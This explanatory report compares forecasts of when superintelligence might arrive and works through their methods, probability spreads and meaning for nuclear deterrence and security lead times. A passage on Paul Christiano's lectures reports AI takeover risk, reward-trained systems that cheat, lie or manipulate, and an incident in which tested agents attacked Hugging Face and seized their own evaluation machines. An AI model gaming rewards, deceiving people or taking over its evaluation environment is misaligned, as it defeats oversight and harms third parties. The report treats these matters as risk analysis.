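# When superintelligence might arrive, and what the answer means for nuclear and security planning

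## What the forecasts predict, and how they are stated

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Nobody has built one yet, but leading AI companies are trying to, and published forecasts of its arrival range from next year to several decades away. These dates matter to governments because nuclear forces, alliances and computer network security depend on programmes that take years to carry out.

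The forecasts cited for superintelligence often predict different events, so it helps to check what each forecaster means before comparing dates. In September 2026 a CBS News report, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, collected estimates of when superintelligence could emerge. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, put it one to ten years away. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected years, if not decades, but he was describing AI that comprehensively matches human skills, which is a lower bar. If he is right, superintelligence is at least that far off, and he and Kokotajlo disagree by more than the gap between their estimates.

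### The milestones in order

Forecasters usually expect the main milestones in roughly this order:

Automated Coder → superhuman AI researcher (SAR) → artificial general intelligence (AGI) → top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) → superintelligence (ASI)

AGI has the least certain place on the line. Here it means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but each forecaster sets a different threshold. The AI company Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this as a forecast of AGI and is sceptical of it, though such a system would be far more capable than an ordinary worker and closer to TED-AI.

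The wording of a forecasting question alone can move the predicted date by decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its main forecasting model, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be fairly close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and the project interprets the survey the same way.

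For this reason the project has largely dropped the word AGI and uses narrower milestones, each with a test. An Automated Coder can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. A SAR can also replace its researchers, meaning the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Beyond coding, a SAR needs what the project calls research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. It need not be good at law, medicine or military planning.

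TED-AI is the general version, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States after being dropped into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It does not have to automate them all at once, since there might not be enough computing power to run that many copies.

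For superintelligence, the project uses the same set-up but requires the gap between the AI and the best human to be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 and the best human 160, a superintelligence would score 280. Others define superintelligence differently. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt its development, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS News that a system smarter than all eight billion people together "would certainly count", which is a far stronger condition than outperforming each person individually.

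All of these milestones measure capability. The TED-AI test concerns what a system could do with a big company behind it, and a country might pass that point with most of its offices and nearly all of its armed forces unchanged. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists other events that people mean when they talk about timelines: the first large effect in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and human extinction. A defence ministry probably cares most about the first two, but few published forecasts give dates for either. Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" loosely enough to cover SAR and TED-AI, so his statement that it has a substantial chance of arriving in 2027 is a weaker claim than it would be under the project's definition.

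### From AGI to superintelligence

The interval between AGI and superintelligence is one of the least settled quantities in the field, so a forecast for AGI does not give a date for superintelligence. The argument for a short interval starts from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Each improvement makes the systems better at research, which speeds up the next improvement. But good ideas also get harder to find, so each further gain takes more research effort than the one before. If the systems' research ability grows fast enough to outweigh this difficulty, the result is an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress.

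The AI Futures Project sums up that race in a number, *b*, which is the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If *b* is below 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and if it is above 1, research still speeds up but each doubling takes longer. For illustration, suppose that the first doubling takes six months and superintelligence is ten doublings away. The ten doublings would take about 19 months if *b* is 0.7 and 13 years if *b* is 1.2.

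Both values come from the project's own work. Its model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that it published in April 2025, implied a *b* of about 0.7. The newer model gave a median of 1.2 with the parameters that the project's forecaster Eli Lifland chose in December 2025. In 38% of those simulations the doublings got faster, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the older model. These figures cover only research taste and leave out growth in the number of chips, which the full model includes and which shortens the wait. Even with that growth, the full model's simulations ranged from a few months between SAR and superintelligence to cases where the explosion fizzled out and further progress had to wait for more computing power.

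The need to run experiments is the main limit on how quickly AI could progress from Automated Coder to superintelligence. A company with a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on a limited stock of chips, and new chip factories and power stations take years to build. But AI might automate chip design and manufacture, or shift towards research that needs fewer experiments. Because of those possibilities, Lifland put the chance of making the transition in under three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%. The 60% figure is a judgement that adjusts the output of a model whose inputs are partly guesses, and Kokotajlo wrote in the same post that he trusted the model less for this interval than for the dates before it. He also thought that disputes over how to model the interval mattered more, for the time being, than evidence about any one parameter. Planners should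 therefore treat a forecast of "AGI in 2030" as compatible with superintelligence in 2031, but also with superintelligence in the 2040s or later.

### "Godlike AI" and the fourteen-year figure

Ian Hogarth (2023) did much to popularize the phrase "godlike AI" with *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay that the *Financial Times* published on 13 April 2023, though he may not have been the first to use it. Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups, used the phrase to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. He warned that it "could be a force beyond our control or understanding".

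Hogarth offered "godlike AI" as a better name for AGI because he thought a three-letter acronym did not convey how much was at stake. This use of the phrase combines AGI and superintelligence, which the forecasters above treat as separate milestones. The phrase now usually means superintelligence at its most powerful, but there is no test for it, so nobody could tell whether a forecast of godlike AI for a given year had come true. Hogarth gave no date for it. He reported that experts' estimates for AGI ranged from a decade to half a century or more, and added that the arrival of godlike AI was exceptionally difficult to predict.

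An estimate of about fourteen years to godlike AI also circulates. It has no known author or published source, so there is no method to examine and no spread of probabilities around the number. Counted from December 2026, it gives a date of about 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* does not support the estimate, although its title names the same year. It describes a world in which governments deliberately delay superintelligence until 2040, and it recommends the delay because it forecasts that the technology would otherwise arrive much sooner. The fourteen-year figure is best read as a claim that superintelligence is as likely as not by about 2040, and judged on any independent evidence for a date around then.

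### How to read a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when a named milestone will arrive. Stated properly, it is a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the 10th percentile date, a 50% chance by the median, and a 90% chance by the 90th percentile.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published all three dates for the Automated Coder in August 2026:

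| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' medians lie within about two years of each other, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. Lifland's 10% date is two and a half years before his median, while his 90% date is more than forty years after it. Such lopsided spreads are common in technology forecasts, because an event cannot arrive earlier than now but an unforeseen obstacle can delay it almost indefinitely. Quoting only the medians would suggest that the three nearly agree, and would leave out Lifland's one-in-ten chance that no Automated Coder arrives until the 2070s.

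A forecast with a median of 2040 can also include a substantial chance of arrival much sooner. The simplest spread gives superintelligence the same chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. For the total chance to reach 50% by the end of 2040, fourteen years from now, that yearly chance must be just under 5%. This gives about an 18% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, and a 25% chance that superintelligence has still not arrived by the end of 2054. A forecaster with a narrower spread, such as a bell curve centred on the end of 2040 with a standard deviation of five years, would put only about 2% on arrival by the end of 2030. Forecasters using either spread would report "2040" if asked for a single date, but their forecasts have very different implications for a planner worried about 2030.

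Most published timelines are also conditional. The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its dates sharply earlier, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A government that thinks a pause or a treaty has a fair chance should expect later dates than these, even if it accepts the rest of the reasoning.

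In some surveys, respondents instead assume that the milestone will arrive before 2100 and estimate when. If a panel gives a 70% chance of arrival before 2100, and a median date of 2050 assuming it does arrive by then, its unconditional probability of arrival by 2050 is half of 70%, or 35%. Its unconditional median is therefore later than 2050.

A forecast can also be conditional on another event. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction (METR, 2025). One question asked for the probability that the rate of AI progress would more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. The answer applies only if that condition is met. Someone who answers 50% and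 thinks the condition has a 20% chance of being met is giving a 10% chance that both things happen.

Forecast dates can also differ between a model's output and the forecaster's overall judgement, and they can change within months. In December 2025 Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he published an overall median of mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that it left out. By August 2026 his overall median was January 2030, about two and a half years earlier.

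### Deterrence and lead time

The forecast dates matter for security planning partly because of second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Nuclear deterrence depends on this capability, because a government has little reason to strike first if it expects devastating retaliation whatever it destroys. States protect their second-strike capability by hiding missiles in submarines, moving launchers around on land and keeping several routes open for orders to reach them. Even without new warheads, a technology short of superintelligence could weaken deterrence if it let one side find the submarines or block the orders.

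Lead time is the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it working. It may be days for a software patch and well over a decade for a new class of submarine. A measure with a ten-year lead time, begun today, will be ready at the end of 2036. Although that is before the median forecast of 2040, the constant yearly chance used above gives a probability of about 39% that superintelligence arrives before the measure is ready.

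## The case for superintelligence within about three years

In the shortest published forecasts, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and the resulting systems soon improve themselves well past human ability, reaching superintelligence by about the end of 2029. If these forecasts are right, a protective measure that takes ten years to build would come far too late.

The most detailed version of this view is the AI Futures Project's update of 10 November 2026. Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Before the update, Lifland's median for a SAR was about 2030, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of one before 2029.

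They changed their minds mainly because of a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The project converts this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even its most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold requires making each researcher much more than 1.7 times as productive. Progress also comes from bigger training runs, and giving researchers better tools does not make those runs grow faster. If bigger runs normally supply half of the progress and better software the other half, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to speed up 1.7-fold. Researchers' productivity would have to rise by even more than that, because better software also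 depends on experiments, which need chips as well as people.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The project's main tool is the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how a leading AI company's systems improve. It tracks effective compute, the amount of computation used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company trains its next system with three times as much computation, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result, effective compute rises sixfold. The model treats a system's ability as a function of effective compute, so each milestone corresponds to a level of effective compute.

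Nobody can directly measure the level at which an Automated Coder appears. The original *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* estimated it from METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecasters extended the trend and guessed what horizon would be long enough to replace a company's coders. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that the answer depended far too much on one parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Changing that parameter could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. The 2032 date in the title came from METR's own, simpler model, published in February, nine months before its report on Anthropic.

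By August the project preferred a different measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the calculation uses uplift minus 1. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would grow from 1 to 19 in about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The project also tried AI company revenue as a measure, and with Kokotajlo's estimates all three methods gave similar dates. The full model adds changes in the supply of chips and staff, and accounts for AI speeding up the trend by contributing to research.

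Once AI does all the coding, the shortage of chips for experiments makes it more important to choose the right experiments. The model therefore also tracks research taste, the skill of choosing them well. It measures the AI's taste in standard deviations from the median human researcher and raises it by a fixed amount each time effective compute doubles. In the simulation, AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own. The effect is small while the AI is better than only the weakest researchers, but becomes large once it is better than most of them. The company has a SAR when the AI's taste matches that of the top human researcher.

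Research effort, in the model, is research taste multiplied by the number of experiments that the company can run in a given time. It determines how fast the software improves:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, a company that has doubled its software efficiency must also double its research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. The model includes recursive self-improvement: better software raises effective compute, which improves the AI's coding ability and research taste, and these add to research effort. Progress accelerates as long as research effort grows faster than improvements get harder to find.

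The project runs the simulation many times with different parameter values and takes its dates from the spread of results. In August it added the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better software, which made the fastest intelligence explosions less likely.

These calculations would matter much less if current methods lacked some essential ability. Kokotajlo dismisses most claims of that kind, because AI has overcome one supposed limit after another over the past ten years. But in December 2025 he named two limits he found plausible. Current systems may be far worse than people at learning continually from experience, and they may need far more data to learn the same thing. He thought AI might reach human level on both within a few years, but said he did not know.

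### Dates from early 2027 to mid-2028

For the November update, the project kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded the simulated histories that did not match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In the histories that remained, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. Most of these histories had AI with about the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the project also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold between May and November is less steep than the rise in most of the histories that matched November alone.

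Filtering a model in this way works well if the model contains the true cause of the surprise. In this model the speed-up was very unlikely, so the remaining histories come from the edge of its range. They may be the wrong ones to keep if METR's estimate is too high or the model leaves out the cause. Lifland and his co-authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. They also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main result.

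The project therefore set several simpler calculations beside the filtered model:

| Method | Date for a SAR | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match the November speed-up | February 2027 | Any cause of the speed-up that is not in the model |
| Research taste, continuing at the recent pace | July or September 2027 | Further acceleration from automated research |
| Research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 | A firm measurement of AI's contribution a year ago |
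| Tom Davidson's toy model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 | Cases where better software alone cannot sustain the acceleration |
| Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 | Further acceleration from automated research |
| Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | Further acceleration, and exaggeration in the reports |

The capability points in the table come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale. Lately, each extra point seems to have added more to research speed than the one before, and the project extrapolates that pattern. The date is December 2027 if staff have accurately reported how much AI helped them over the past year. If AI gave no meaningful help twelve months ago, the date is July, because all the growth must have happened since then.

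Davidson's calculation is the weakest support for the early dates. It puts superintelligence about a year away if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone, without more chips, but sceptics doubt that it can.

The better argument uses methods that assume no further acceleration. If research taste and Anthropic's automation levels keep rising at their recent rates, each implies a SAR in 2027, and the productivity reports imply one in 2028. Someone who doesn't expect an intelligence explosion can therefore still forecast an early SAR. To dispute this, a critic has to argue that the recent pace is mismeasured, that it will fall, or that the last stretch of human research skill is much harder to automate than the stretch before it.

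However, the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them use roughly one year of data from one company, Anthropic. An error in those data would move most of the dates together. Staff reports are especially doubtful. METR found that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while progress as a whole had only about doubled. Scarce chips could explain part of that gap, and so could people overestimating how much a tool helps them.

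Work outside Anthropic also gives some reason for doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI on real tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. Benchmarks favour tidy problems with answers a computer can check, but a lot of research work is not like that.

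For superintelligence to arrive before 2030, the interval after a SAR also has to be short. The project's forecast suggests that it will be, since a chance of around one half that TED-AI arrives before 2028 leaves only months between a SAR that arrives during 2027 and TED-AI. This forecast depends on the feedback loop in the project's model, and there is no past case of automated AI research to check it against. Ajeya Cotra of METR also said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). "Naively" is an important qualification, because the estimate extends a trend without allowing for obstacles.

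### Christiano's lectures and Hinton's response

Paul Christiano argued for a similar time range with much less modelling. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made ChatGPT possible, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, speaking only for himself.

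Christiano began by claiming there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as one citizen has of stopping the US military.

His argument for speed relies on mathematics, where AI produced a surge of results in October 2026 that, in his judgement, surpassed the previous decade's advances. Machine learning resembles mathematics in many ways, he argued, so AI research could see a similar surge. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported that he also acknowledged that machine learning is messier and that its experiments need scarce computing power. But the leading companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it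 than into automating mathematics. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years and thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely. If the next four years resemble the period since 2018, he said, there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster.

The comparison with mathematics makes a sudden jump in AI research more plausible, but it is uncertain how far the comparison applies. A computer can often check a proof in minutes, while a company may have to run a new training method for weeks on a large share of its chips to find out whether it works at full scale. Christiano's concession about computing power therefore concerns the same bottleneck that limits the intelligence explosion in the AI Futures Model.

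He also argued that training AI by rewarding high scores, as companies do, produces systems that want high scores and will cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He pointed to an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI attacked the software company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. In his view the agents followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that they did not come to treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take control of everything.

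Christiano gave several probabilities, under different conditions:

- If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip".
- With realistic policy responses the risk would be lower but still "exceptionally high".
- He put the risk of a takeover next year at about 10%, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported on 17 November.

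In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). He now gives 10% for the coming year alone. If the following two years were equally risky, the total would be about 27%, and he says that much of the risk lies beyond the coming year. He seems to have become considerably more worried in two months, although the September figure may describe a slightly different event. He also told his audience that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any such number, and that anyone who gives one is expressing a personal opinion.

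A probability of takeover does not convert directly into a date for superintelligence. Powerful AI could arrive and remain under control, so its arrival is more likely than a takeover. But many AI agents might also overthrow a government without being superintelligent in the AI Futures Project's sense. Christiano's lectures are best read as a warning that dangerous abilities could arrive within three years, and perhaps within 6 to 18 months. Security planners may find that estimate more useful than a date for superintelligence.

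Geoffrey Hinton, who hosts the lectures, won a Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI. On 11 November he said he was terrified to hear Christiano suggest that a takeover could happen within 18 months. He planned to relay the warning to a group of government leaders that Friday and see how they reacted, La Nouvelle Tribune reported. Hinton takes the warning seriously, but he was repeating Christiano's time range and did not offer a separate estimate. In December 2024 he had put the risk that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%, which is compatible with superintelligence arriving in 2028 or in the 2040s.

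### What AI companies have forecast, and what they stand to gain

Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, one of the earliest dates given by any large company and now only a few months away. Redwood Research put the chance of the forecast coming true at about 6%. METR's report suggests that the forecast was too early, but perhaps not by much. Human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon play a larger role.

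Anthropic has a commercial reason to expect powerful AI soon, since investors will pay more for a company that may be about to build it. It also wants legislation, which seems more urgent if timelines are short. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the leading companies to slow down together, and in December he set out five elements he wants in an AI law, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. A joint slowdown would hold back Anthropic's rivals, but it would also delay Anthropic's own products, so a wish to sell them does not fully explain why Amodei is asking for one.

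OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, by March 2028, and says it is "making strong progress". But companies set targets partly to motivate staff, attract recruits and reassure investors. Meeting this target also would not necessarily mean having a SAR, because a system could advance research while OpenAI still needed its human researchers. Even so, the date is close to the later end of the AI Futures Project's calculations, and OpenAI sees internal results that outsiders do not.

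Some people on the other side also have money at stake. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Nvidia would lose sales if governments acted on forecasts that superintelligence is near.

Independent forecasters have fewer commercial interests but are not entirely disinterested. The AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, campaigns for a pause followed by an international agreement, partly because it fears that China could steal the methods for training a SAR. Christiano leads a group working on a fallback in case today's methods of controlling AI fail. The researchers also form a small circle. Mother Jones noted that Cotra and Christiano are married and that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation for its access. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, saying that publishing it would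 help competitors. Several of these people shortened their timelines in the same week, largely in response to one document that outsiders cannot fully check.

### Disagreement among those who expect it soon

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November forecasts but thinks some people have gone too far. In his newsletter, thezvi, he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worried that readers were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He also thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no significant probability.

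Mowshowitz disagrees with the project about how much METR's report should have changed people's minds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, and that people who moved their dates sharply in November were making up for not having listened earlier. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3-fold this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If Mowshowitz is right, much of the jump in the forecasts reflects old evidence that forecasters had discounted, and planners should not expect every future report to bring the dates forward by as much.

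Most of the wider community worried about AI takeover also expects the extreme risks to be a few years away, and Christiano's warning that a government could fall within six months remains an outlier. Part of the disagreement arises because exponential forecasts are very sensitive to the assumed growth rate. Kokotajlo's uplift calculation from August gives May 2028 for an Automated Coder if the excess doubles every five months. The date would be November 2027 with the 3.5-month doubling time that the project derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, and June 2029 with an eight-month doubling time.

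## The case for roughly ten to twenty years, where the fourteen-year estimate falls

A middle group of forecasts puts human-level AI (AGI) in the 2030s or 2040s, which implies superintelligence around 2040 or somewhat later. Most of these forecasts cover only AGI. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten and worked on *AI 2027*, is one of the few forecasters in the group who have also given numbers for the step from AGI to superintelligence.

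### Scott Alexander's estimates

Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, posted on Astral Codex Ten by June 2026, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He argues that AI is already intelligent enough in one sense, since it can answer quantum physics problems that demand more intelligence than most office work. It falls short because it gets confused, makes things up and has a poor grasp of its own situation. He thinks METR's time horizon trend suggests that AI is overcoming these weaknesses fast enough to reach human level near the early end of his range. His later dates allow for the trend stalling.

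He then estimates three intervals, each starting when AGI arrives:

| What the interval ends with | 25% chance it is shorter than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion: AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |
| Superhuman AI: obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| "Bostromian superintelligence": given labs and factories, could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

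Of the three, superhuman AI is closest to the definition of superintelligence given at the start, although Alexander's term allows a different system to lead in each field. Bostromian superintelligence, which he names after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is closer to what people mean by godlike AI.

Alexander expects the step from expert to genius to be quick because AI has often crossed larger gaps in a few years. In chess and Go, AI went from beating some professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. Diffusion is slower. Workplaces took about 20 years to adopt the personal computer widely after it became invaluable for most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than the PC, so Alexander's median for its diffusion is ten years. Regulation could lengthen that, though he notes that it has delayed the self-driving car company Waymo by only about five years.

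Alexander's median estimates are four years for superhuman AI and ten for diffusion, so he thinks AI will probably surpass the best humans before most employers have finished adopting AGI. A government that watches employment figures for signs of approaching superintelligence might therefore see little change until it has arrived.

### Why the medians do not add up

The median of a sum is not usually the sum of the medians, so adding four years to 2034 doesn't show that Alexander expects superhuman AI in 2038, nor does adding ten show that he expects Bostromian superintelligence in 2044.

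Suppose that AGI will take 1, 8 or 20 years, with equal chances, and that the next step will take 1, 10 or 50, also with equal chances. The medians are 8 and 10, which add up to 18. If the two delays are independent, there are nine equally likely totals: 2, 9, 11, 18, 21, 30, 51, 58 and 70 years. The median total is 21, which is more than 18 because a long delay in either step can outweigh a short one in the other. If the shortest, middle and longest delays always occur together, the only possible totals are 2, 18 and 70, so the median is 18.

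Alexander's medians also move later if one draws smooth curves through his percentages and treats the steps as independent. The median for superhuman AI moves from 2038 to about 2043, and the median for Bostromian superintelligence moves from 2044 to the mid-2050s. The two steps are probably linked, since recursive self-improvement would shorten both and a chip shortage would lengthen both. His figures therefore suggest superhuman AI between about 2038 and 2043, which is where the fourteen-year estimate falls. On the same curves, the chance of Bostromian superintelligence by the end of 2040 is between about a third and a little under a half, so 2040 would be early for godlike AI by his reckoning.

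In the scenario Alexander finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and Bostromian superintelligence in the late 2030s. These dates are earlier than his medians because his distribution has a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later but doesn't change the most likely outcome. All his estimates assume no nuclear war or comparable catastrophe and no international pause on AI research.

His diffusion figures led one Astral Codex Ten reader to a related mistake. The reader multiplied together the 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and the 25% chance of diffusion within three years, and concluded that AI had a one-in-sixteen chance of replacing half of knowledge workers by 2030. Another reader doubted that the odds multiply that way, and was right to, because multiplying treats the two as independent. It also leaves out other routes to the same result, such as AGI in 2028 followed by a two-year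 rollout. One in sixteen is therefore too low unless an early AGI would tend to spread slowly.

### Surveys of researchers

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the largest survey that supports a date near 2040. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. Their combined forecast gives a 50% chance of this by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 round. This standard is higher than Alexander's for AGI because it covers every task and includes cost, but a machine could meet it while being only slightly better than the best humans.

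*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes how AI Impacts chose its respondents. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

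AI company staff seem to expect faster progress than outsiders do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading labs. *The AI expectations gap*, by Anthropic economists (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Company staff see unpublished results, but people who already believed in rapid progress may also be more likely to take those jobs. Including more company staff in a survey would make its median forecast earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

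As in the 2023 round, the date was far later when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation. It was 2098, compared with 2042 for tasks, and AI Impacts' researchers could not fully explain the gap. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends combining the task and occupation answers, because earlier summaries showed only the tasks. Combining the 2024 answers this way would give a date later than 2042, so the survey supports 2040 less strongly than its headline result suggests.

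Respondents to a smaller and more recent poll expected AGI sooner. The news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported the results. The poll defined AGI fairly modestly, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. They were more cautious about superintelligence, which about 21% placed six to ten years away and 13% more than 25 years away, while 6% said it was already here. These shares are not enough to calculate a median, and with only 103 respondents, each person counts for about one percentage point.

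### Panels and crowd forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed its standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

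The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2057. These implied figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

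Strictly, panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. *Introducing LEAP* reports that after a critic objected to an earlier question of this type, the institute changed its report to make clear that the figures were predictions about panellists' opinions. Agreement could come well after AGI does. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll think that AGI already exists, but most of their colleagues evidently disagree.

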